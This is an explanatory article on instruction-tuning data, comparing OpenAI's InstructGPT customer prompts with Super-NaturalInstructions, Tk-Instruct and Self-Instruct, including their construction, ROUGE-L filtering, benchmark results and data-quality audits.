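# Synthetic Instruction Data as a Substitute for Real User Prompts: Super-NaturalInstructions, Self-Instruct and Later Methods

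## Instruction tuning and the prompts OpenAI collected from users

Synthetic instruction data are requests that a language model has written, usually along with answers, for use in training language models. Developers use them for instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model that can only continue text learns to carry out requests. The more obvious source of requests is people who already use a model for their own purposes. In 2022, OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models partly on prompts (the text a model receives before it begins to write) that customers had typed into earlier versions. OpenAI did not release the collection, and *The Flan Collection* (Longpre and Roberts, 2023) still described it as proprietary a year later.

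Researchers who had no customers to collect prompts from built substitutes. Super-NaturalInstructions recast existing language-processing tasks as instructions, and Self-Instruct had a language model write new ones. Whether these can replace real prompts depends on how much the real prompts helped, which is harder to determine from OpenAI's results than it might seem.

### From continuing text to following requests

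A base model has learned only to continue text, so it responds to a request with whatever might plausibly come next in a document, which may not be an answer. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike of OpenAI described asking GPT-3, the company's base model, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. He said it might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were "text on a random webpage". In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and got three more requests for stories. The usual workaround is to put solved examples in the prompt, so that the likeliest continuation is another solution. One example isn't always enough. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that more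 than half of the base models' outputs were unusable with one example, and the researchers moved to three. Some newer base models, though, answer without such help. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 maths questions with no formatting. The Qwen2.5 models responded with an answer every time and DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often. The researchers suspect that Qwen's pretraining text already contained questions paired with answers. Anyone who tests an instruction dataset on a "base" model today should first check how well the model already follows instructions.

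Instruction tuning is further training of a base model on instructions paired with good answers. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. Each training example has an instruction ("Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?"), often an input (the review), and an output (the desired answer). Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the model is still trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), as in pretraining. Only the data change, and after enough examples the model answers instructions instead of continuing the text. Much of the underlying ability is already there before tuning. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), the base version of Llama 3 70B, with eight worked examples in its prompt, beat its tuned counterpart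 on grade-school maths, 95.4% to 91.5%. However, a 3B model rose from 29.0% to 67.2% on a harder maths set after tuning. Lambert warns against concluding that tuning is superficial. A few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on chat evaluations, but they don't always improve harder capabilities.

Supervised training shows the model one answer per prompt and makes each token of that answer more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole responses and also pushes the model away from bad ones. In OpenAI's version, hired labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each response a score r so that the difference r(A) − r(B) estimates the log odds that a labeler would prefer A to B. OpenAI then adjusted the tuned model so that its responses scored higher, with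 a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Supervised training therefore needs a written answer for every prompt, the reward model needs rankings, and the reinforcement learning itself needs only the prompts. Lambert describes a further stage in current practice, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Much of the field's attention shifted to this stage after 2024.

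### How OpenAI got its prompts

The customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web interface for trying OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), customers submitted them to an early InstructGPT model that the company deployed in January 2021. Whenever a user switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI displayed a notice that their prompts might be used for training. OpenAI left out traffic from customers' finished applications because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground.

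Ouyang and colleagues then removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept at most 200 from any one user ID (the paper's appendix gives the limit as roughly 200 per organization). Without a cap, one customer running the same template thousands of times could dominate the set. The researchers also split the data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both the training set and the validation or test sets. Otherwise, a model could have scored higher on the test because it had seen a customer's template in training. Finally, they filtered personal details out of the training prompts.

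OpenAI could not collect instructions from users until it had a model that people would give instructions to. GPT-3's users had learned to write prompts for a model that continues text. One of the paper's example GPT-3 prompts is a heading for boys' names followed by two names and an empty third place. This makes a base model produce baby names, but it is of little use for training a model to follow requests. So for the first InstructGPT, OpenAI asked its labelers, contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI, to write prompts themselves. Some prompts were arbitrary tasks, written for variety. Others consisted of an instruction with several example queries and responses. Labelers based a third group on the use cases that people had stated when they applied to join the waitlist for OpenAI's service. To protect the applicants, a separate labeler first reduced these use cases to vague, high-level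 tasks. Prompts in this third group are an early instance of user-oriented instructions, which are requests that someone writes to resemble what users might ask.

The training sets held about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, with very different mixtures of authors.

| Training stage | What labelers added | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | A written answer | 11,295 | 1,430 |
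| Reward model | A ranking of responses | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 |

Labelers wrote about 89% of the prompts for supervised training, but that figure overstates how many distinct instructions they wrote, because OpenAI built several training examples out of a single instruction by pairing it with different sets of solved queries. Labelers' prompts averaged 437 tokens and the answers to them 38, while customers' prompts averaged 153 tokens and the answers 88. The solved queries probably explain much of the extra length of the labelers' prompts. Still, those prompts alone would have been a poor guide to the length of a typical customer request or of the reply it called for.

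### What the customers asked for

Labelers sorted the reward model's prompts into ten use cases. This gives a prompt distribution, meaning the kinds of request in a collection and how often each occurs. The examples below paraphrase prompts that OpenAI's researchers wrote to imitate real ones.

| Use case | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a Facebook ad for a product, aimed at parents |
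| Open question answering | 12.4% | Say who built the Statue of Liberty |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books to read next |
| Chat | 8.4% | Play a sarcastic chatbot that answers reluctantly |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a text for a second-grader |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate a text's sarcasm from 1 to 10 |
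| Other | 3.5% | "start with where" |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of a story supplied in the prompt |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in a news article |

For outsiders, these percentages and several dozen imitation prompts were the best available description of what users wanted from a language model, but they described a narrow group. OpenAI admitted most users from a waitlist whose first members were its own employees, and over 96% of the dataset was in English. The reinforcement-learning prompts averaged about six per customer, which implies about 5,000 customers. They were experimenting in a test interface in 2021 and early 2022, with a model much weaker than any current one, so the table is a historical record and a poor template for a dataset built now. The contrast with the material that academic researchers were using at the time remains more relevant.

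### The comparison with FLAN and T0

FLAN and T0 are academic instruction-tuned models from 2021, and the names also refer to their training data. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues grouped 62 existing datasets into 12 types of task and wrote ten templates for each dataset. A template is a sentence with slots that a program fills from each record. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by requesting a movie review instead of a classification of one. For T0, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, put out an open call, and 36 contributors from 24 institutions wrote templates in whatever style they liked. One template is a question about whether a hypothesis is true if a premise is true, with "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the possible answers. Both projects succeeded by the researchers' own standards. FLAN beat GPT-3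 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples, although FLAN had not been trained on any task of the type being tested.

Ouyang and colleagues wanted to know how well a model tuned on such data would serve their customers. They tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, so every model in the comparison started from the same base. They cut T0's 96 million examples to about a million to match FLAN's 1.2 million, and tried more than one learning rate. For each collection, they kept the version of the model that their reward model scored highest on customer-style prompts. On FLAN the score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so more of the same data would probably not have helped.

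Labelers then compared responses to prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to training. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, each with a margin of error of four points. The academic data had helped somewhat, since both models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen set of examples in its prompt. But both did worse than OpenAI's supervised-only baseline, a GPT-3 model trained on labelers' written answers without reinforcement learning. The paper calls them "slightly worse", which understates the gap. Labelers preferred FLAN's answer to the baseline's on only 29.8% of prompts, and T0's on only 26.8%. The baseline had trained on about 13,000 prompts, while the other two had each trained on some 900,000 examples.

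OpenAI offered two explanations. The first is poor coverage, meaning that public datasets contain few or no examples of much of what users want. Researchers build these datasets around tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification, question answering and, to some extent, summarization and translation. But classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, whereas open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The second is low diversity, meaning that the prompts in a dataset are too similar to one another. Ten templates over one dataset yield thousands of examples that all ask for the same thing, and Ouyang and colleagues doubted that public datasets could easily match the variety of inputs that real users would care about.

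The test favors OpenAI's models because its prompts came from the same Playground as the training prompts. But reinforcement learning on customer prompts made GPT-3 worse at several public academic benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP. OpenAI reduced these declines by mixing some of the original pretraining text back into training, but InstructGPT still scored lower than plain GPT-3 on those two sets and on translation. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the broadest instruction-following model would be trained on both customer prompts and academic datasets.

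### Prompts, answers and training

InstructGPT and the academic models differed in who wrote the prompts, who wrote the answers and how the models were trained, so the 78% and 79% don't measure the value of real user prompts alone.

| Model | Prompts | Answers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | Researchers' templates over existing datasets | Taken from the datasets | Supervised |
| T0 | Volunteers' templates over existing datasets | Taken from the datasets | Supervised |
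| OpenAI's supervised baseline | 89% labelers, 11% customers | Labelers | Supervised |
| InstructGPT | The same, plus far more customer prompts | Labelers, then the model's own under a reward model | Supervised, then RLHF |

The baseline was trained without reinforcement learning and still beat FLAN and T0 about seven times in ten, so the remaining difference is the combined effect of prompts and answers. Labelers had invented most of the baseline's prompts, so a lack of real prompts cannot be the whole reason the academic models lost. Invented prompts may do nearly as well as real ones if their writers have users in mind. The answers may have mattered more than the prompts, since labelers wrote new ones instead of reusing a dataset's labels or reference texts. The 1,430 customer prompts may also have had an effect out of proportion to their number. The comparison cannot separate these possibilities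 because it changes prompts and answers at once.

Testing whether synthetic prompts can substitute for real ones means measuring how much worse a model performs when its prompts don't come from users, while keeping the source of the answers and the training method the same. Few studies do this. Many synthetic datasets take their answers from a stronger model, so a good result may be due more to that model than to the instructions. InstructGPT is also an imperfect point of comparison, because researchers outside OpenAI could test only the versions it offered to customers, under names such as text-davinci-001. OpenAI disclosed that these versions used the same human feedback as the paper's models but a slightly different training method.

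### Measuring overlap with ROUGE-L

Builders of synthetic sets also need a cheap way to tell whether a new instruction merely repeats an old one. Many have used ROUGE-L, one of several measures that *ROUGE* (2004) introduced for comparing a machine's summary with a human's. ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence of two texts, the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Take "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the mat". The longest common subsequence is "the cat on the mat", 5 words. Dividing by the length of each text gives 5/6 both times, and the usual score is the harmonic mean of those two fractions:

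ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R), with P = 5/6 and R = 5/6, which gives 0.83.

Identical texts have a ROUGE-L score of 1, and texts with no word in common have a score of 0. Researchers use ROUGE-L both to discard near-copies among new instructions, as Self-Instruct does, and to grade a model's output against a reference answer. It does not measure meaning. "List five uses for salt" and "List five substitutes for salt" score 0.8 although they need different answers, while "Summarize this article" and "Give me the gist of the text below" score 0 although they ask for the same thing. Instructions with low ROUGE-L scores against one another therefore vary in wording, but they may still all be the same kind of request.

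## Turning existing research tasks into instructions: Super-NaturalInstructions and Tk-Instruct

In OpenAI's comparison, models tuned on FLAN and T0 lost to InstructGPT nearly four times in five. One possible remedy was a much larger public collection with fuller instructions. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) gathered 1,616 tasks of 76 types, each task with a written definition and worked examples. Tk-Instruct, trained on part of this collection, outscored InstructGPT on task types absent from its own training. Researchers and students supplied the training tasks, so the result seems to show that developers can do without users' prompts, although the strength of that evidence depends on what the test contained.

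### Collecting and checking the tasks

The project began with 61 tasks based on the instructions that dataset creators had written for their crowdworkers. According to Ecosyste.ms' *A Repository of Language Instructions for NLP Tasks*, a copy of the project's code page, the organizers opened a public repository with those tasks in June 2021 and called for contributions in September. The collection eventually had 88 contributors, including language-processing researchers and practitioners who answered the call and Arizona State University students who added tasks as a class project.

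Most of the tasks came from existing public datasets. Contributors could also use by-products of crowdsourcing, such as workers' ratings of paraphrased questions, or make up simple artificial tasks, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. If a dataset's creators had written instructions for their crowdworkers, the organizers encouraged contributors to reuse them, because those instructions had to be clear enough for an ordinary reader to follow.

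Every task follows the same schema. A definition fully explains how to get from an input to an output. Examples then show inputs with correct outputs (positive examples) or wrong ones (negative examples), each with a short explanation. The instances are the inputs to be solved, each with a list of acceptable outputs. The organizers capped instances at 6,500 per task so that large datasets would not dominate. The 61-task version had separate fields for things to avoid and points to emphasize. According to the Allen Institute for AI's *Introduction* to the data, the team gave up some of that detail to collect more tasks. Definitions still average 56.6 words, compared with 8.2 for FLAN's instructions and 24.8 for those in PromptSource, the prompt collection used to train T0. The average task has 2.8 positive examples, 2.4 negative examples and about 3,100 instances, for a total of 5 million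 instances.

An automatic test first checked each submission for missing fields, duplicate instances and heavily unbalanced labels. One or two other contributors then checked that an average speaker of the language could do the task from the instructions alone. This usually took four to six rounds of revision over several days. Finally, three crowdworkers commented on each English task, and one of the researchers revised the text in response. The 576 non-English tasks did not go through this last step because good crowdworkers were hard to find in other languages.

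The definitions and examples in the collection are under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, but the instances keep the license of the dataset they came from, so anyone who reuses the collection should check the license for each task.

### One task in full

This word-analogy task, with its definition and explanations slightly condensed, is from the test set.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Definition | The input has the form "A : B. C : ?", where B is a tool for doing A. Replace the question mark with a suitable tool for doing C. |
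| Positive example | Input: "eat : fork. cook : ?" Output: "pan". Explanation: people can use a fork to eat and a pan to cook. |
| Negative example | Input: "dig : shovel. wash : ?" Output: "sink". Explanation: a sink is not a tool for washing. |
| Instance | Input: "cut : knife. wash : ?" Acceptable outputs: "soap", "washcloth", "detergent", "rag". |

A model that answers "sponge" gets no credit, although most people would accept that answer. Some plain mistakes also got through review. In the original, the explanation of the negative example mentions a knife, which belongs to some other example. A grammar-correction task has a reference answer that contains the word "becuase". A third task requires the keyword that best describes the focus of a medical abstract, and its acceptable answers for one paper on antidepressant overdoses include "California", "Female" and "Human". All three are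 among the dozen tasks the researchers printed as representative, so the rest probably contain many more such errors.

### The split and the training of Tk-Instruct

Super-NaturalInstructions reserved 12 whole task types for evaluation, to test whether a model could handle unfamiliar tasks. These types contain 154 tasks, 119 of them in English. It also dropped any training task built from the same dataset as a test task, since the model might otherwise have seen the same passages in training, which left 757 English training tasks. The test was therefore stricter than one that holds back only new instances of familiar tasks.

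The test types are still mostly classic research problems. In six of the twelve types, which cover 73 of the 119 English tasks, the answer is usually a label or a few words. Textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) alone accounts for 24 tasks. The other six types include writing titles, rewriting questions and turning tables of restaurant data into sentences. None of these types resembles the brainstorming and open-ended writing that made up over half of OpenAI's customer prompts.

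Tk-Instruct starts from T5, a Google model that had learned to fill in gaps in web text. For each training example, a program writes a prompt containing the task's definition, two positive examples, an instruction to complete the next example, and a new input. The model learns to produce the acceptable output. The default format leaves out negative examples and explanations. The largest version has 11 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It trained for 1,000 steps of 1,024 examples each, which took four hours on Google's TPU chips.

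### Results

All the models received a definition and two worked examples with each test input. The ROUGE-L scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100 and cover the 119 English tasks. For the last column, crowdworkers compared models' answers with the reference answers on ten instances of each of 60 tasks, and gave credit for any answer at least as good as the reference.

| Method | Parameters | ROUGE-L | At least as good as the reference |
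|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the input | – | 14.2 | 15.2% |
| Copying an example's output | – | 28.5 | – |
| T5, adapted to continue text | 11 billion | 30.2 | – |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 | 40.0% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 | – |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 | 64.6% |
| Tk-Instruct | 3 billion | 54.3 | 64.1% |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 | 76.9% |
| Supervised training on the test tasks | 11 billion | 74.3 | – |

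The last row is a ceiling that the researchers estimated by tuning T5 on 1,000 solved instances of each test task. Tk-Instruct came within about 12 points of it without having seen any of those instances. Its lead over InstructGPT depends on the sample of instances. Ecosyste.ms' *Tk-Instruct* (2022), a copy of the model's code page, lists another run with different instances and an updated scoring script, in which the 11-billion-parameter model scored 60.1 and InstructGPT 52.1.

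A multilingual version of Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT on the 35 non-English tasks by 66.1 to 52.8. This result is less informative than it seems, because 30 of those tasks are cause-and-effect classification. Copying the output of one of the worked examples scored 50.3.

### More tasks or more examples

The researchers ran most of their further experiments on the 3-billion-parameter model. When they trained it on random subsets of the tasks, its score rose log-linearly, meaning by a roughly constant amount each time the number of tasks doubled. It was 48.4 with 128 tasks and 54.3 with all 757, so each doubling was worth about

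(54.3 − 48.4) / log₂(757 / 128) ≈ 2.3 points.

If the trend continued, this model would need about ten times as many tasks to match the larger model's score of 62.0. Model size and task variety could partly substitute for each other. T5-large, which has 770 million parameters, scored 48.0 when trained on all 757 tasks, roughly the same as the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128.

Extra examples of the same task helped much less. Scores rose from 48.5 to a peak of 54.7 at about 64 examples per task and were slightly lower after that. With 64 examples per task, the whole English training set has fewer than 50,000 examples. A builder with limited resources should therefore add new tasks before adding more examples of each one.

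The figure of 64 probably depends on the training settings, though. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, got 52.8 from the 770-million-parameter model with 200 instances per task, compared with the original 48.0. They also used a higher learning rate, larger batches and more passes over the data, so the extra instances may explain only part of the gain.

### Definitions and worked examples

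Another experiment varied what the model saw in training and what it saw in the test. These are ROUGE-L scores for the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Trained with | Tested with definition only | Tested with two examples only | Tested with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples only | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

Definitions and examples each helped, and they worked best together. But a model trained on only one of them did poorly when given only the other. The model trained on examples alone scored less than half as high with a definition alone as it did with examples. This matters for chatbots because most people type a request without giving two solved examples first. A model trained on both definitions and examples came within three points of the models trained on just one, even on their own formats.

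Writing negative examples was a poor use of contributors' time, at least for a model of this size. Adding two of them to the format left the score unchanged at 54.3, and adding explanations as well lowered it to 52.6.

Much of the text in the definitions was also unnecessary. *Did You Read the Instructions?* (Yin, Vig and colleagues, 2023) labeled each part of every English definition by its function and retrained models with one kind of content missing. On validation tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 53.6 with full definitions and 43.9 without the list of possible labels and their meanings, which was no better than with no definition at all (44.3). Removing the descriptions of the input lowered the same model's score by only two points, and the 770-million-parameter model improved without them.

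Yin and colleagues then let an algorithm delete phrases from each definition as long as the trained model's score did not fall. For the larger model, it deleted 59% of the tokens, and the score on fresh instances of the same tasks rose from 50.3 to 53.1. A more practical approach was to rewrite each definition as three labeled fields for the input, the action and the output. This raised the smaller model's test score from 47.5 to 50.8 and the larger one's from 54.1 to 55.6. The lesson for a builder is to state the permitted answers precisely and keep the rest short. It may not carry over to open-ended requests, which have no list of permitted answers, and Yin and colleagues say their analysis applies mainly to typical research tasks. The larger model also made more use of the additional detail, so a current model might use it even more.

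### How much of the gain is format

If a model does well without most of a task's definition, it may not be following the instruction in the ordinary sense. Kung and Peng tested this by cutting down the definitions used to train the 770-million-parameter model. They kept only the possible labels for classification tasks, and for generative tasks they removed the definition entirely, leaving the worked examples. The model did almost as well as one trained on the full definitions.

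They also compared the models with random guessing among the valid labels, which got 42.6% of the classification answers exactly right. The untuned model got 12.8%, mainly because only 27% of its answers were valid labels. After training on just one instance per task, 97% were valid and accuracy was 43%, so this 30-point gain came almost entirely from learning to answer in the right form. With 200 instances per task, accuracy reached 52%, about nine points better than guessing.

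Format also explains part of T0's low score on this benchmark. Only 65% of its classification answers were valid labels. When Kung and Peng restricted its answers to valid labels, its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 51.3%, so how a model phrases its answers can greatly affect its score. T0 then scored above a 770-million-parameter Tk-Instruct under the same restriction (47.1%). That doesn't show that T0's training data were better, because this Tk-Instruct was much smaller and had trained on only ten instances per task. T0 remained far behind on generative tasks, where the restriction does not apply.

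Removing definitions had a larger effect on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on instructions written by another language model, which Kung and Peng also tested. Its score on generative tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8. This isn't a like-for-like comparison, because Alpaca had not been trained on the stripped-down format. Still, the drop suggests that task wording affects a model tuned on varied requests more than one tuned on a fixed schema with solved examples.

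### Whether Tk-Instruct beats InstructGPT

It does on this benchmark, and the crowdworkers' ratings show that the lead is not just a product of ROUGE-L. But the lead varies by task type.

| Test type | InstructGPT | Tk-Instruct, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | 49 | 65 |
| Coreference resolution (what a pronoun or blank refers to) | 50 | 66 |
| Answerability (whether a text contains the answer) | 57 | 70 |
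| Data to text | 47 | 53 |
| Question rewriting | 65 | 70 |
| Title generation | 38 | 40 |
| Grammar correction | 86 | 88 |

Tk-Instruct is far ahead of InstructGPT on tasks where the answer is usually a label, but only slightly ahead where the model has to write a sentence or a title. The label tasks are the least like OpenAI's customer prompts, and they are also the ones where familiarity with the expected form of an answer helps most. Tk-Instruct had been trained on that form in 757 other tasks, while InstructGPT had only the definition and the two examples to go on. Kung and Peng restricted T0's answers to valid labels but not InstructGPT's, so these studies don't show how many of InstructGPT's errors were errors of form.

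ROUGE-L probably adds a little to Tk-Instruct's lead. The metric gives higher scores to answers that share words with the reference, and a model trained on many similar references learns to write like them. The 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT by 2.2 points on ROUGE-L, while crowdworkers rated the two about equal. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.998 between ROUGE-L and the crowdworkers' ratings, but they calculated it across only five systems, one of which just copied the input. Because the systems differed so widely in quality, the correlation is weak evidence that ROUGE-L can measure small differences between good models. On some tasks the metric hardly works. In grammar correction, copying the faulty sentence unchanged scores 87, one point more than InstructGPT and one point less than Tk-Instruct.

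The benchmark also provides little evidence about long answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the collection is skewed toward short outputs, and they limited GPT-3 and InstructGPT to 128 tokens per answer. The crowdworkers compared each answer with the dataset's own reference, so a model got full credit for matching a terse or clumsy reference, and a more helpful answer could not score higher.

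The researchers compared Tk-Instruct with text-davinci-001, an early version of InstructGPT, which they queried in May 2022 on only 20 instances per task to save money. They could not check whether OpenAI's private training data included any of the test tasks. Overlap would most likely have raised InstructGPT's score, so it is a poor explanation for Tk-Instruct's lead. Overlap is a bigger problem for later models. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) left OpenAI's newer versions out of this benchmark because they had been trained on recent user data and probably on the test set.

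The same paper reran the test with definitions only, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. GPT-3, which had scored 45.0 with two worked examples, fell to 6.8 and mostly produced irrelevant or repetitive text. InstructGPT scored 40.8 and Tk-Instruct 46.0, so Tk-Instruct led by about five points instead of ten. GPT-3 tuned on 50,000 instances from Super-NaturalInstructions reached 49.5. Comparing this tuned model with InstructGPT is the fairest comparison, since both started from the same base and differed only in their later training. It still favors the model whose training data match the test, and the researchers attribute the higher scores to similar instruction style and formatting.

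OpenAI's comparison of InstructGPT with FLAN and T0 had the opposite bias. InstructGPT and Tk-Instruct each won on the kind of prompt it had been trained on. Tk-Instruct's result therefore supports training on research tasks if the model will classify, extract and rewrite text to a written specification. It is weak evidence about training a general assistant. When people later judged answers to user-oriented instructions, GPT-3 tuned on public datasets of this kind did much worse than GPT-3 tuned on instructions it had generated itself.

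## Generating instructions with an untuned model: Self-Instruct

Super-NaturalInstructions needed 88 contributors and several rounds of review per task. Self-Instruct, which Wang and colleagues introduced later in 2022, gives most of that work to GPT-3. Starting from 175 seed tasks written by people, the model writes new instructions with inputs and outputs, and the researchers then tune the same model on the results. Because GPT-3 writes the outputs itself, the gains can't come from distilling a stronger model.

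Because GPT-3 is a base model, the researchers give it documents to continue, such as an unfinished list of tasks, instead of requests. The most likely continuation of such a list is another task.

### The seed tasks

The researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote the 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one solved example. They aimed for varied, interesting uses of a language model and did not consult existing datasets. One task is to suggest exercises for losing belly fat at home, and another is to write an email turning down a job offer. Only 25 of the tasks are classification tasks, so the seeds are closer to user-oriented instructions than to the Super-NaturalInstructions test. On average, a seed instruction has a ROUGE-L score of just 0.21 with the most similar instruction in that test.

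The seeds also influence what GPT-3 writes. Wang and colleagues note that coding tasks in the prompt make new coding tasks more likely, which is a reason to choose seeds with the intended users in mind.

### From a list of tasks to a training example

The procedure has four steps. An invented instruction, "Tell me if the following email needs a reply today", shows what happens at each one.

In the first step, a program draws eight instructions from the pool of existing tasks, six written by people and two generated earlier by GPT-3 to increase diversity. The program numbers them under the heading "Come up with a series of tasks" and ends the prompt with "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list until it finishes on its own, reaches the length limit or gets to a sixteenth task, so each request yields at most seven new instructions. Suppose GPT-3 writes the email instruction as task 9.

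Next, GPT-3 is used to classify the new instruction as a classification task or not, meaning a task with a small, fixed set of possible answers. The prompt lists other instructions, each followed by "Yes" or "No", and ends with the new one. (The paper's text mentions 12 classification tasks and 19 others, but the prompt in its appendix has 7 classification tasks and 12 others.) For the email instruction, GPT-3 should continue with "Yes".

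In the third step, GPT-3 writes inputs and outputs in an order that depends on the previous answer. It writes the input first for most tasks, but for classification tasks it writes a label and then an input to fit it. Here it might write "Needs a reply today", followed by an email from a client who must have an answer by five o'clock, and then "Can wait", followed by a newsletter. The researchers adopted this order because inputs written first tended to share one label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences, and a model trained on such data could do well by always giving the same answer.

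Finally, a filter discards instructions that are too similar to existing ones. A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.7 against every instruction already there. One seed task is "Tell me if the following email is a promotion email or not". It has 12 words, the new instruction has 10, and their longest common subsequence has 7 ("tell me if the following email a"). The score is therefore

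2 × 7 / (10 + 12) ≈ 0.64,

and the new instruction passes this comparison. "Tell me if the following email is a complaint or not" would score 0.87 against the same seed and fail, although spotting complaints is a different task. The filter removes repeated wording, and some useful tasks go with it.

Other rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs or are unusually long or short. They also remove examples that are duplicates, that give different outputs for the same input, or whose output merely repeats the input. The overlap check needs only the instruction, so a builder can save money by running it before generating any inputs.

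The researchers used different settings for each kind of request.

| Request | Temperature | Presence penalty | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write new instructions | 0.7 | 2 | 1,024 |
| Identify classification tasks | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Write inputs and outputs | 0 | 1.5 | 300 |

Temperature controls how often the model chooses a token other than the most likely one, which it never does at a temperature of 0. The presence penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. GPT-3 could therefore choose less likely tokens when generating tasks, but always chose the most likely token when solving them.

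Self-Instruct joins each instruction to its input and trains GPT-3 to produce the output. For classification tasks, it moves the label back to its usual place after the input. It also varies the layout, for instance by including or leaving out the word "Task:", so that the model doesn't depend on one format. Training runs for two epochs, with the loss computed only on the output tokens.

### Yield and cost

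Self-Instruct produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. Generating them cost about $600 at OpenAI's price of $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, or a little over a cent per instruction. Tuning GPT-3 on the full set cost another $338.

Self-Instruct averages 1.6 examples per instruction, whereas Super-NaturalInstructions has far fewer tasks but thousands of instances of each. Tk-Instruct had gained more from additional tasks than from additional examples of the same task, so covering many tasks with few examples each is a sensible use of a small budget. Only 22% of Self-Instruct's instructions are classification tasks, and 44% of its examples have no separate input, much like a typical chatbot request.

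The generated text is short, however, averaging 15.9 words for instructions and 18.9 for outputs. An average output is therefore roughly 25 tokens, compared with 88 for the answers OpenAI's labelers wrote to customers' prompts. The 300-token limit on everything GPT-3 wrote for one instruction probably contributed. Anyone who wants long answers would have to raise that limit and choose seed tasks with longer outputs.

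To show how varied the instructions are, Wang and colleagues used a parser to find each one's main verb and its object, as in "write a story". The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for only 14% of the set. But the parser found such a pair in only about half the instructions, so these combinations made up about 28% of those it could classify. The count also doesn't measure how often users make each kind of request.

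### The audit

One of the researchers checked 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one example for each.

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all the parts valid? | 54% |

GPT-3 was much better at inventing tasks than at solving them. If the sample is representative, roughly 38,000 of the 82,439 examples are flawed. In one, GPT-3 responded to "What is your salary?" with Python code. In another, the task was to find the best-paid of several job candidates, but the input was a meaningless list of numbers and the output was "Highest salary".

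The true error rate may be higher, because the auditor seems to have been lenient. One example that passed explains how to tie shoelaces by wrapping the lace around the shoe several times and tucking in the end. People also introduced some mistakes. The fixed prompt for generating inputs and outputs includes a human-written task to extract country names from a paragraph, and its sample answer lists "English", "German" and "Chinese". The prompt gave GPT-3 that answer every time it generated examples for a non-classification task.

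### Why wrong answers can still teach

Supervised training reinforces wrong answers as much as right ones. But the errors vary, while nearly all the examples respond to the instruction instead of adding to it, give roughly the kind of output requested, and then end. If GPT-3 had labeled the client's urgent email "Can wait", the example would still show that the answer is one of two short labels with nothing after it. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument, noting that most of the faulty examples were partly correct or at least in the right format.

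Later experiments support this view. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained the base model Llama-2-7B on 1,030 answers with the instructions removed. With a language model as judge, it beat a version trained on the same answers with their instructions 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned model beat that version only 2.4% of the time. Yet the untuned model already gave an instruction's own answer a higher probability than another instruction's answer about 80% of the time. Apparently, it needed to learn what answers look like more than which answer belongs to which instruction. The answers were carefully selected, so the experiment doesn't show that bad ones are harmless.

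Other studies put the errors in the prompt. Kung and Peng trained models on prompts whose worked examples were deliberately wrong. With up to 50 training instances per task, these models did almost as well as models that had seen correct examples, but with 200 they fell slightly behind. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) reports that training on altered instructions can make a model more resilient to messy requests from users. Neither study directly tests the effect of wrong outputs, which are Self-Instruct's main problem.

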